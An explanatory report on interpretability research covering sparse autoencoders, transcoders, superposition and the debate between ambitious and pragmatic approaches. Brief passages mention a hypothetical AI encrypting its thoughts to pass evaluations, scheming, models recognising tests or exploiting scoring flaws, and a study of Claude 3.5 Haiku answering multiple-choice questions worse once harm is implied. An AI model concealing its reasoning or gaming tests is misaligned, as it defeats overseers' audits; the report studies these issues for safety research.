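# Interpretability research: where the field stands and what it would take to fund more of it

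## What interpretability research studies and how it became a field

Interpretability is research into what AI models compute internally and why they behave as they do. It is needed because of how developers make these models. They choose a network design and a training procedure, run the procedure over a large body of data, and get a file of numbers, the model's weights, whose individual values nobody chose. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights or more. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in their 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. In a 2026 interview published by Harvard, *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box" because every number inside is open to inspection, but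 "we just don't know what it means yet".

The field has two branches. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Behavioural interpretability infers how a model works from its outputs on controlled inputs. Researchers also classify methods by the access they need. White-box methods use the model's weights or the numbers it computes while running. For example, a researcher might record the output of the twentieth layer as the model answers a medical question. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. A researcher might ask the same medical question twice, changing the patient's sex the second time, and compare the answers.

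### How a transformer turns text into activations

Most current work concerns the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token by a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers. At every position in the text there is one running list, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

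new stream = old stream + output of the attention block + output of the MLP block

This description, like the one by Barez and colleagues, leaves out some rescaling steps. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the contributions of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore examine a single component's contribution separately, which would be much harder if each layer replaced the previous layer's output.

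The attention block moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more of the earlier position's value the head copies to the later position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A head matches the second "Aunt" to the earlier passage and copies information about "Sally" forward, making "Sally" the likely next word.

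The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. One common function is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Much of a model's stored knowledge seems to enter the stream here. In another of Sawant and Krejčí's examples, a sentence about Michael Jordan, one layer may contribute a representation of the man and another a representation of sport, and the two together may yield a representation of talk about basketball. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores give the probability that each token comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

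An activation is the list of numbers a layer produces while the model processes an input. One example is the contents of the residual stream at the second "Aunt" after layer ten. Activations differ with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the model represents internally, such as "is written in French". Features often correspond to directions in the space of the model's activations. If an activation has 4,000 numbers, one can treat it as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, where French text may lie further along a particular direction than English text does.

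A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. In a simplified example from a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model has three neurons, and its activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] over many texts about cats. The probe measures how closely a new activation points in that direction. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations or remove one, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that makes chat models refuse more requests when it is added and fewer when it is removed. Barez and colleagues caution that a model may also represent refusal in other ways.

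A circuit is a set of internal components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For example, predicting "Sally" after "Aunt" when "Aunt Sally" has appeared earlier in the text takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information to each position about the token before it, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before. The later head uses this information to match the current "Aunt" to that position, and copies "Sally" as the prediction. The later head is called an induction head, and the two heads together form the best-known circuit in the field.

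### Superposition

In language models, a neuron (a single entry in one of these lists) rarely stands for just one feature. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that a human would see as unrelated. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

An example with three features and two dimensions shows how this can work. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper, at 120 degrees to the other two. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5. We store an input by adding up the arrows of its active features, and read a feature back by measuring how far the sum extends along that feature's arrow.

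If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU, which turns negative readings into zero, then restores the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first and second features are both active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the stored point is the centre of the page, which also represents no active features. No method of reading could tell those two cases apart, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out when they work through this example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

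So the scheme works well only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. If each is active half the time, more than half do. In language, features tend not to occur together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text about the Eiffel Tower, which will hardly ever need features for quantum physics. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, with overlaps far smaller than 0.5.

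The triangle has the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps for three directions of equal length in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that for *d* features in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs sum to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. For three features in two dimensions, this bound is 1.5, which the triangle meets exactly because each of its six ordered pairs contributes 0.25.

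Networks can learn such arrangements in training, without anyone designing them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generated artificial inputs whose features they knew, and trained small networks to compress the inputs into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. When a network had two dimensions for five features, and most features were active in each input, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare and equally important, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. A network without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were.

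Shi and colleagues analyze two features that lie on a single line and point in opposite directions. As the features become rarer, a ReLU can recover them with arbitrarily small error, but the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either one. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the model represents.

Researchers do not yet know how far these findings apply to large models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Polysemantic neurons are the usual evidence for superposition, but they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues show that if two features at right angles are both rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. Barez and colleagues therefore still classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

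### Studying a model from the outside

Researchers in behavioural interpretability change one part of a model's input, keep the rest the same and compare the outputs. Often they use a counterfactual prompt, which is the same text with one fact or phrase altered. They can also add a persona, an instruction to answer as a certain character, which helps show whether a behaviour is general or tied to a role. The same method can reveal omissions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Suppose a researcher plants a hint in an exam question and the model switches to the hinted answer. If its written reasoning cites only other reasons, that reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

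*Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges explanations of this type by whether they help someone predict what the model will do on related, altered inputs, because nobody can check the true cause of a model's behaviour directly. Its pipeline, CHIVE, collects a model's responses to many prompts, picks out the unexpected ones and edits the prompts to find what caused each. It produced thousands of explanations from real user conversations. These explanations cover only behaviour, and the paper expressly excludes the model's internal computation and training data. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) applies a similar idea to properties that a separate classifier can score, such as bias, and looks for the parts of a prompt that shift the score. The search takes a lot of computation with long prompts, since the model has to run again for every variation.

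None of this is the same as capability benchmarking, although both use only inputs and outputs. Take a model that screens job applications. A benchmark runs it over a fixed set of CVs and reports how often its verdict agrees with that of expert recruiters. A behavioural interpretability study changes the applicant's name, or the gap in the employment record, and finds out which changes flip the verdict. Two models can earn the same benchmark score by quite different routes, as Barez and colleagues stress, one of them relying on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. A well-chosen counterfactual can expose the shortcut; the score cannot. (Usage varies here. Barez and colleagues count benchmarks and red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke bad outputs, among behavioural methods too.)

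One experiment can also combine the two branches. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) starts with a behavioural measurement, in which the model processes the same fixed response under two different prompts and the differences in next-token probabilities are recorded at each position. It then trains a small module to edit the residual stream at one layer so that the model under the first prompt produces the probabilities it had under the second, which ties the change in behaviour to a place inside the model.

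### From distributed representations to sparse autoencoders

Researchers were looking inside neural networks well before anyone called it a field. Barez and colleagues trace this work to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that networks can learn distributed representations, which encode a concept as a pattern over many units. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman tracked the internal states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word. In 2014, after deep learning's first practical successes, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the filters of the image classifier AlexNet and found that early layers responded to edges and later ones to increasingly complex patterns. Others found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Researchers did nearly all of this work by hand, studying one neuron at a time.

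Between about 2016 and 2019, language researchers made probing systematic by training probes on layer after layer to see whether the activations contained information about parts of speech, sentence length or grammatical structure. The work attracted wide interest, and according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), the first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Probing also drew criticism that persists. In poorly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so a high score could reflect what the probe itself had learned. Even a well-designed probe shows only that information is present in an activation, not whether the model uses it.

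Computer vision had a separate tradition, whose standard tool was the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced a classifier's output. By 2020 researchers had good reason to distrust these maps, because some hardly depended on the model's weights. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach from saliency. He and his colleagues published their work as the Circuits thread in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021. They treated an image model as features connected by understandable algorithms. Several of them then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. In 2021 they described their aim as reverse engineering, similar to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

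Results on transformers followed quickly. Anthropic researchers described induction heads in 2022. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit that a small model uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Neel Nanda and colleagues reconstructed how a tiny network had learned modular arithmetic. The toy models of superposition also suggested a way to deal with polysemantic neurons. If a layer stores many rarely active features in overlapping directions, an algorithm might recover them. Researchers came to use sparse autoencoders for this, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cites this sequence as evidence that a theoretical idea can lead to a usable instrument. The underlying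 mathematics of sparse coding dates from the 1990s. In 2023 the method yielded readable features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting millions of features from models with billions of weights.

Disappointment soon followed. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that decomposed the same model found different sets of features, and a feature that had seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to vaguely religious or awestruck text, and sometimes to text with no visible connection to God. Researchers have since split over whether to keep trying to explain models completely or to work on narrower safety problems.

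### The dispute over "mechanistic"

When the Circuits group moved from images to language, the subject already had a research community, and the two groups had little contact for some time. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newcomers as people from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, who had often joined because of the argument that language models might pose an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Language researchers who came across the work complained that it reinvented their methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also records the reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight than the older studies.

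The label still caught on. Students were asking for mechanistic interpretability, funders were paying for it, and many language researchers adopted the name for work they were already doing. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four meanings of the term. In the narrowest, a study must identify causal mechanisms inside the network that lead from input to output. A broader technical sense includes any study of a model's internals. The other two senses are social, with one covering work by the community that grew out of the Circuits thread and the other covering all interpretability research on AI.

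These definitions give odd results when applied. A popular 2022 guide by Nanda classed activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its counterpart from another, as mechanistic, but classed the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Some researchers want an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output. Induction heads, the standard success story, would not meet that standard because they account for only part of the path. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for work in their survey, that it engage with model internals and that it base causal claims on intervention, yet they include work on tracing behaviour to training data that they say meets neither.

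A probe that detects deception, a vector that makes a model more deceptive and an account of how the model computes a deceptive answer may all be called "mechanistic", but they support very different conclusions. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from finding that an activation carries some information about a feature to giving an account that predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to. The grade of a claim is a better guide than the label for judging a proposal or a result. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call for philosophers to be permanent partners in clarifying the field's concepts.

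### Who does the work

The survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, whose affiliations are a fair sample of the field. Most are at universities, including Oxford, MIT, Edinburgh, Tel Aviv and the Technion. Others work at Anthropic, the start-up Martian, or the non-profits EleutherAI, which builds and releases open models, and LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded to work on safe AI. Naomi Saphra, who wrote the history of the quarrel, is also an author, so the two communities now write together.

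Company teams have the advantage of working on the models their employers sell. Anthropic used both probes and sparse autoencoders in the safety assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, including to estimate how often the model recognised that it was being tested. University groups more often study models whose weights are public, using shared tools such as TransformerLens. This open-source library, originally created by Nanda, lets researchers record, replace or delete activations in models like GPT-2 without large computing resources. Start-ups that specialise in interpretability recruit from the universities. When Fel, the researcher with the glass box, gave his interview, he was leaving Harvard's Kempner Institute for one of these start-ups, Goodfire.

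Many people enter through training programmes instead of a doctorate. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which Saphra and Wiegreffe name as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Many others enter through workshops, where the old division is still visible. BlackboxNLP continues within the ACL conferences but has had trouble attracting mechanistic researchers, who prefer general machine-learning conferences. They have also founded their own meetings, including one at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and a New England series that began the same year. Much influential work still appears only as company reports or blog posts, without peer review, and Barez and colleagues print such references in a different colour in their overview of methods.

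## The case for reverse-engineering models completely

Some researchers still pursue the goal Chris Olah's group set in 2021, known as ambitious interpretability, of recovering the whole program of a trained network in a form that people can read. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, treated superposition as the first obstacle and the size of modern models as the next. The fullest recent defence is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. Gao counts Anthropic's work on tracing circuits as part of the programme, though he notes that it gives up some rigour to reach large models. The start-up Goodfire, in *on optimism for interpretability*, rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Most people who share the aim work on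 pieces of it. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Bianka Kowalska and Halina Kwaśnicka call reverse engineering the field's primary objective and add that most current research covers only fragments.

### Why its defenders want the whole mechanism

Proving that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is much harder than proving that it contains one, which takes only a single example. A proof of absence has to cover everything the model computes. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one could still exist in the other 70%. Auditors who examine only part of a model, such as the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, can claim only that they found nothing in that part. Behavioural tests leave a similar gap, since nobody can try every input. A reader who replied to Gao described an extreme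 case, an AI that encrypts its own thoughts and passes every evaluation people can devise. Defenders of the ambitious view conclude that only a complete account of a model could rule out hidden failures.

Gao's own case rests mostly on two other arguments. First, a programmer who scatters print statements through a faulty program learns a little from each run and may form a misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger shows at once how many assumptions were wrong. Gao expects the same gain from mechanistic understanding, especially when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, as when researchers suspect it of scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). Second, later systems will probably differ a great deal from today's, and people who know why a safety technique works are more likely to foresee when it will fail. Gao compares working without that knowledge to toggling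 settings in broken software until it happens to run.

Another reader argued that if developers use an interpretability tool to decide which behaviour to train away, they also reward the model for evading the tool. The reader thinks this limits how useful narrow tools can become, and that a deeper understanding of the model would let developers correct the cause of a fault. This is a conjecture, because nobody yet understands a large model deeply enough to try it.

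### Sparse autoencoders

The programme's basic tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a longer list of feature strengths *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

z = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z

E and D are tables of learned numbers and b is a list of learned offsets. Each column of D is one dictionary entry, meaning one direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength. Dictionaries are usually several times larger than the activation. With an expansion factor of 8, an activation of 4,000 numbers gets 32,000 entries. Training adjusts E, b and D over a large body of text to minimise

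loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second charges for feature strength, at a price λ that the researcher chooses.

The three arrows set 120 degrees apart in the discussion of superposition can serve as a dictionary of three entries for two dimensions. An activation of (3, 0) lies along the first arrow. Strengths of (3, 0, 0) reconstruct it with zero error, and so do strengths of (4, 1, 1), because the second and third arrows together cancel one unit of the first. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.6 for the first solution and 1.2 for the second, so training favours the sparse one.

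Now suppose the encoder measures how far the activation extends along each arrow and subtracts 0.1. The readings are 2.9, −1.6 and −1.6, which the ReLU turns into (2.9, 0, 0). The error is 0.1² = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.58. The total, 0.59, is slightly better than the 0.60 for a perfect reconstruction. Training therefore makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are present, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

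Newer designs avoid this. A Top-k SAE keeps only the *k* largest readings, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150, and drops the penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any reading above it unchanged. In the standard design, researchers fix the length of every dictionary entry at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by doubling the length of the entries and halving the strengths.

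The SAE doesn't label the directions it finds. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, often with the help of another language model. Anthropic is still refining SAEs, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include work on a "turn-averaged" version.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activation at one place in the model and leaves open how the model produced it. A transcoder goes further by imitating a component. It reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, with a sparse layer of features in between:

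z = ReLU(E·h_in + b)

h_out ≈ D·z + c

Here c is another list of learned offsets. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the residual stream at layer 5 can write to the MLP outputs of layer 5 and every later layer, so features in later layers don't have to encode the same information again.

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build what they called a replacement model, which Barez and colleagues describe in detail. Ameisen's team replaced all of a model's MLP blocks with the transcoder's reconstructions and kept the attention blocks. To study one prompt, they first ran the original model and recorded each head's attention pattern and how the model rescaled its activations. They then held these values fixed in the replacement model and added a correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors. With these adjustments, the replacement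 model reproduces the original's activations on that prompt exactly.

Fixing the attention makes the remaining route from one feature to another linear, so influences simply add up. The influence of a source feature on a target feature is

influence = strength of source × Σ (r · J·w)

where *w* is the direction the source writes at a given layer, *J* describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention carry that contribution to the target's position, and *r* is the direction the target reads. The sum runs over the layers at which the source writes before the target reads.

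In the earlier example, representations of Michael Jordan and of sport combine into one of basketball. If the Jordan feature has strength 2 and writes at two layers, with r·J·w equal to 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other, its influence on the basketball feature is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.8. If the sport feature contributes 0.5 and everything else −0.1, the basketball feature's reading is 1.2, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold. Researchers repeat the calculation for all active features, working back from the predicted token to the words of the prompt. This produces an attribution graph, which they have to prune and group before anyone can read it. They can then test the graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the output shifts as the graph predicts.

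The exact match on a single prompt is little evidence of how well the transcoder has captured the model, because the corrections guarantee that match. In a harder test without the corrections, Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model entirely on transcoder reconstructions, and its most likely next token agreed with the original model's on only about half of the prompts. These prompts were short texts of the kind the transcoder was trained on. Barez and colleagues point out that there is little evidence from larger models or unfamiliar inputs.

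### A mechanism traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates* includes a study of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. They then added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to use the answer to do harm. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what random guessing would give, so the model was not consistently choosing the wrong option.

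The team tested three explanations using features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one shared dictionary for many layers. The first was that the threatening sentence changes which answer the model represents as correct. In 93% of cases the "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option, which counts against this. The second was that attention heads pick out the right answer as usual and a later layer reverses the choice. This also failed, because the heads were often already attending to the wrong option.

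The remaining explanation is how these heads match queries to keys. Normally, a query feature for "an answer is needed here" matches a key feature for "correct answer", and the head copies the letter of that option. A threatening prompt activates a query feature that the team named "refuse and redirect", which lowers the attention score when paired with a key feature for harmful content. This pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option instead, so that the heads attended to it less, raised accuracy to 81%.

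The researchers predicted the effect of an intervention and then observed it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The same feature also appears to be involved when the model declines to diagnose a user's symptoms or to write a fake invoice. But the account is incomplete. Weakening the harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, and the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the team could not characterise. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

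The study also shows a limit of the standard attribution graph, which takes attention patterns as given. In Haiku, the explanation depended on why the heads attended where they did, and the researchers needed a separate analysis of attention to find it.

### Models trained to be easier to read

All the tools so far are meant to untangle a finished model. Researchers can instead train a model with simpler internals. An early attempt, from 2022, replaced the usual function in the MLP block with one that makes neurons compete, so that a strong neuron suppresses the others. More neurons then each responded to a single concept. But this local constraint moved the superposition into the suppressed neurons, which still carried a mixture of features at low strength that the following rescaling step could amplify again.

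Gao and colleagues (2026), whose method Barez and colleagues summarise, constrained the whole network by keeping only the largest weights in every table after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in the sparsest models fewer than 1% remained. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others, which makes a computation far easier to follow by hand.

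Gao compares the results with the 2022 circuit for completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 in all, and did not explain the MLP blocks. In the sparse models, behaviours of roughly similar complexity needed about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a researcher could often understand the circuit fully in a day. The test was also slightly stricter, because the team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the pretraining text, while the earlier work used averages over text from the task alone.

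The comparison is a little unfair, as Gao admits, because the 2022 team had to explain an existing model while his team built new ones. He guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models, for example by tying a sparse model's representations to those of an ordinary model on a narrow range of text. He also says that neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. So even in sparse models, researchers have explained only selected behaviours, not a whole model.

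At a fixed size, a sparser model is easier to interpret but worse at its task. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models reach the same level of performance with smaller circuits. But the researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than commercial language models have. Training sparse models also takes substantially more computation than training ordinary ones.

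### The objection from scale

Critics of the ambitious programme point out that its dictionaries leave part of every activation unexplained. Even a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the dictionary captured the model's computation, since two networks can compute the same output in different ways. Circuits are also incomplete. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in its target behaviour. Researchers can still find mechanisms, but these gaps weaken any claim that a mechanism is absent.

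Some defects lie in the dictionaries themselves. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the entries can be dead, meaning that they almost never become active. This wastes capacity, and researchers can partly repair it by resetting dead entries to examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. Feature splitting is harder to deal with. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a feature for "bank" may divide into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is useful, or into detectors for the bare word in various contexts, which is not. Nobody can say at what size a dictionary would be complete. (Two training runs can also yield different dictionaries, which makes explanations harder to verify.)

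Absorption matters most when researchers treat an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent. Suppose the word "short" produces an activation made of one unit of "starts with S" and one unit of "short", in perpendicular directions. Reconstructing it with two separate features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct it at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The loss therefore favors a "short" feature that includes part of the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" feature stays inactive even though the word starts with S. An auditor who treats an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of honesty could be wrong for the same reason. Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for the general concept and comparing it with the feature, but they need to know in advance which concept to check.

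Size makes everything more expensive. By Barez and colleagues' formula, a full cross-layer transcoder for a model with *L* layers, activations of *d* numbers and an expansion factor *e* has

e·d²·(L² + 3L)/2

parameters. With 32 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and an expansion factor of 32, this comes to about 300 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with those dimensions, has 8 billion. Doubling both depth and width multiplies the transcoder's size by about fifteen. Training one for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, took some 3,844 hours of computation on Nvidia's H100 chips. Barez and colleagues call the step to frontier models intractable for now. Crosscoders are cheaper, because their size grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the Haiku study shows that they reach commercial models, with an unexplained remainder.

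Some researchers doubt that better dictionaries are the answer. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, notes that some SAE features don't correspond to anything people can interpret and act on. It suggests either rethinking the basic unit of analysis or querying and editing models in natural language.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has proposed a more radical solution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his claim that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that neurons are legible units after all. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles", apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity, have one main function. If other teams confirm this, researchers could avoid much of the trouble with dictionaries, because neurons don't need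 to be reconstructed. Some OpenAI staff called the work historic, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, reportedly thought it was merely fine. Mowshowitz considers it important but oversold. Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons act together.

### Whether the findings outlast the transformer

Gao's argument about later systems depends on findings carrying over to them. Researchers designed transcoders and attribution graphs around the MLP blocks and residual stream of a transformer, and other architectures compute differently. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a hidden state that they update token by token. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once, so a researcher can't simply study the next token. Many transformers now also contain mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these layers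 has many small MLPs, called experts, from 8 in some models to 256 or more in others, and a router sends each activation to a few of them. Changing one activation can change which experts respond in later layers, and the researcher has trouble separating the effect of that rerouting from the effect of the activation itself.

The usual reply is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar solutions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat this idea, the universality hypothesis, as a possible way to extend findings from toy models to large ones. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for a weak form, in which the same computational patterns recur, and fragile evidence for a strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge. In practice, according to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space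 models, including H3 and BASED. Researchers have also adapted steering vectors and some circuit methods to Mamba and similar designs, with varying success.

These cases support Gao's point about general principles. An engineer can learn from induction heads that a sequence model needs some way to look up and copy earlier text, and build that into a new design. A complete circuit diagram of one model is less likely to carry over to other models, and if only the weak form of universality holds, researchers may have to redo much of the detailed work for each new model family.

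### Whether a complete account is possible

Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the field can still measure progress towards it. One test is to replace a model's activations with activations simulated from written explanations of its features, and another is to remove everything outside a proposed circuit. In both cases, researchers then check whether performance drops. On the strictest versions that Gao and his colleagues can devise, every existing method scores exactly zero. He therefore proposes starting with weaker tests and tightening them. He hopes that researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 from an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

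The evidence from small networks is mixed. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn the mathematical operations of groups. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and gave a broader explanation that included them. The field converged on a better answer, but each earlier account had looked sound after careful testing. A January 2026 post that links to Gao's essay discusses models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remained uninterpreted.

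One reader of Gao's essay doubts that the goal is attainable. AI systems absorb much of the world's detail from their training data, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't help, because a perfect answer still requires proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. Good heuristic arguments might be enough without proof, but models often compensate when a researcher removes a component, and some attention heads work against the answer that others promote. At that point, the reader sees no clear reason to call the work ambitious. The reader still wants the research to continue, because its methods seem more likely than others to work on very different systems.

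Barez and colleagues argue that any description simple enough for people to follow leaves out some of what the network does. Researchers would already have to understand the omitted part to judge whether it matters.

These objections weaken the argument about absence most, because it requires a complete understanding of the model, and no current method comes close to providing that for a large one. Gao's other two arguments need only a partial understanding. The Haiku study ruled out two plausible explanations with an incomplete dictionary, and induction heads influenced new designs although they account for only part of what any model does.

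## The case for working on immediate safety problems with the simplest method

Pragmatic interpretability starts from a concrete safety problem and uses the simplest method that solves it. Two prominent teams have moved to this approach after years of pursuing complete reverse engineering. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

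### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

The team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to go well. It looks for research that will pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. By that standard, the team was disappointed with both its own progress on reverse engineering and other people's.

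Google DeepMind lists several obstacles. Features overlap across layers as well as within them, and dictionaries such as SAEs still leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. Models also compensate when a researcher removes a component, so the experiment misrepresents what the component did. An attribution graph explains one prediction at a time, but in newer uses a model reasons at length, calls tools and reacts to the results. That computation is far longer than one pass through the network, and chance affects which tokens the model picks.

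Meanwhile, models have become more interesting to study because they now show behaviour that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising when they are being tested or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Researchers have also become better at deliberately training a known flaw into a model, so they can check whether their methods find it.

The team's experience with SAEs most influenced how it thinks about measuring progress. It spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, judging new designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The designs improved, but nobody could say how much an improvement mattered or how small the error had to be. The researchers learned more when they tested SAEs on specific tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did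 poorly at removing knowledge from models. They did help researchers find things nobody was looking for, such as internal representations of whether the model can recall facts about a named person. The team concluded that SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them, and cut back its own work on them.

The team calls reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't ask others to stop doing it. But it thinks the next researcher to join the field will probably achieve more by working on a safety problem in a current model. It also wants ambitious work to show results on practical tasks, and Gao's camp disagrees. A method that aims to rule out hidden mechanisms might have little practical use until it is nearly complete, so it could score badly on such tasks for years even if the approach was sound.

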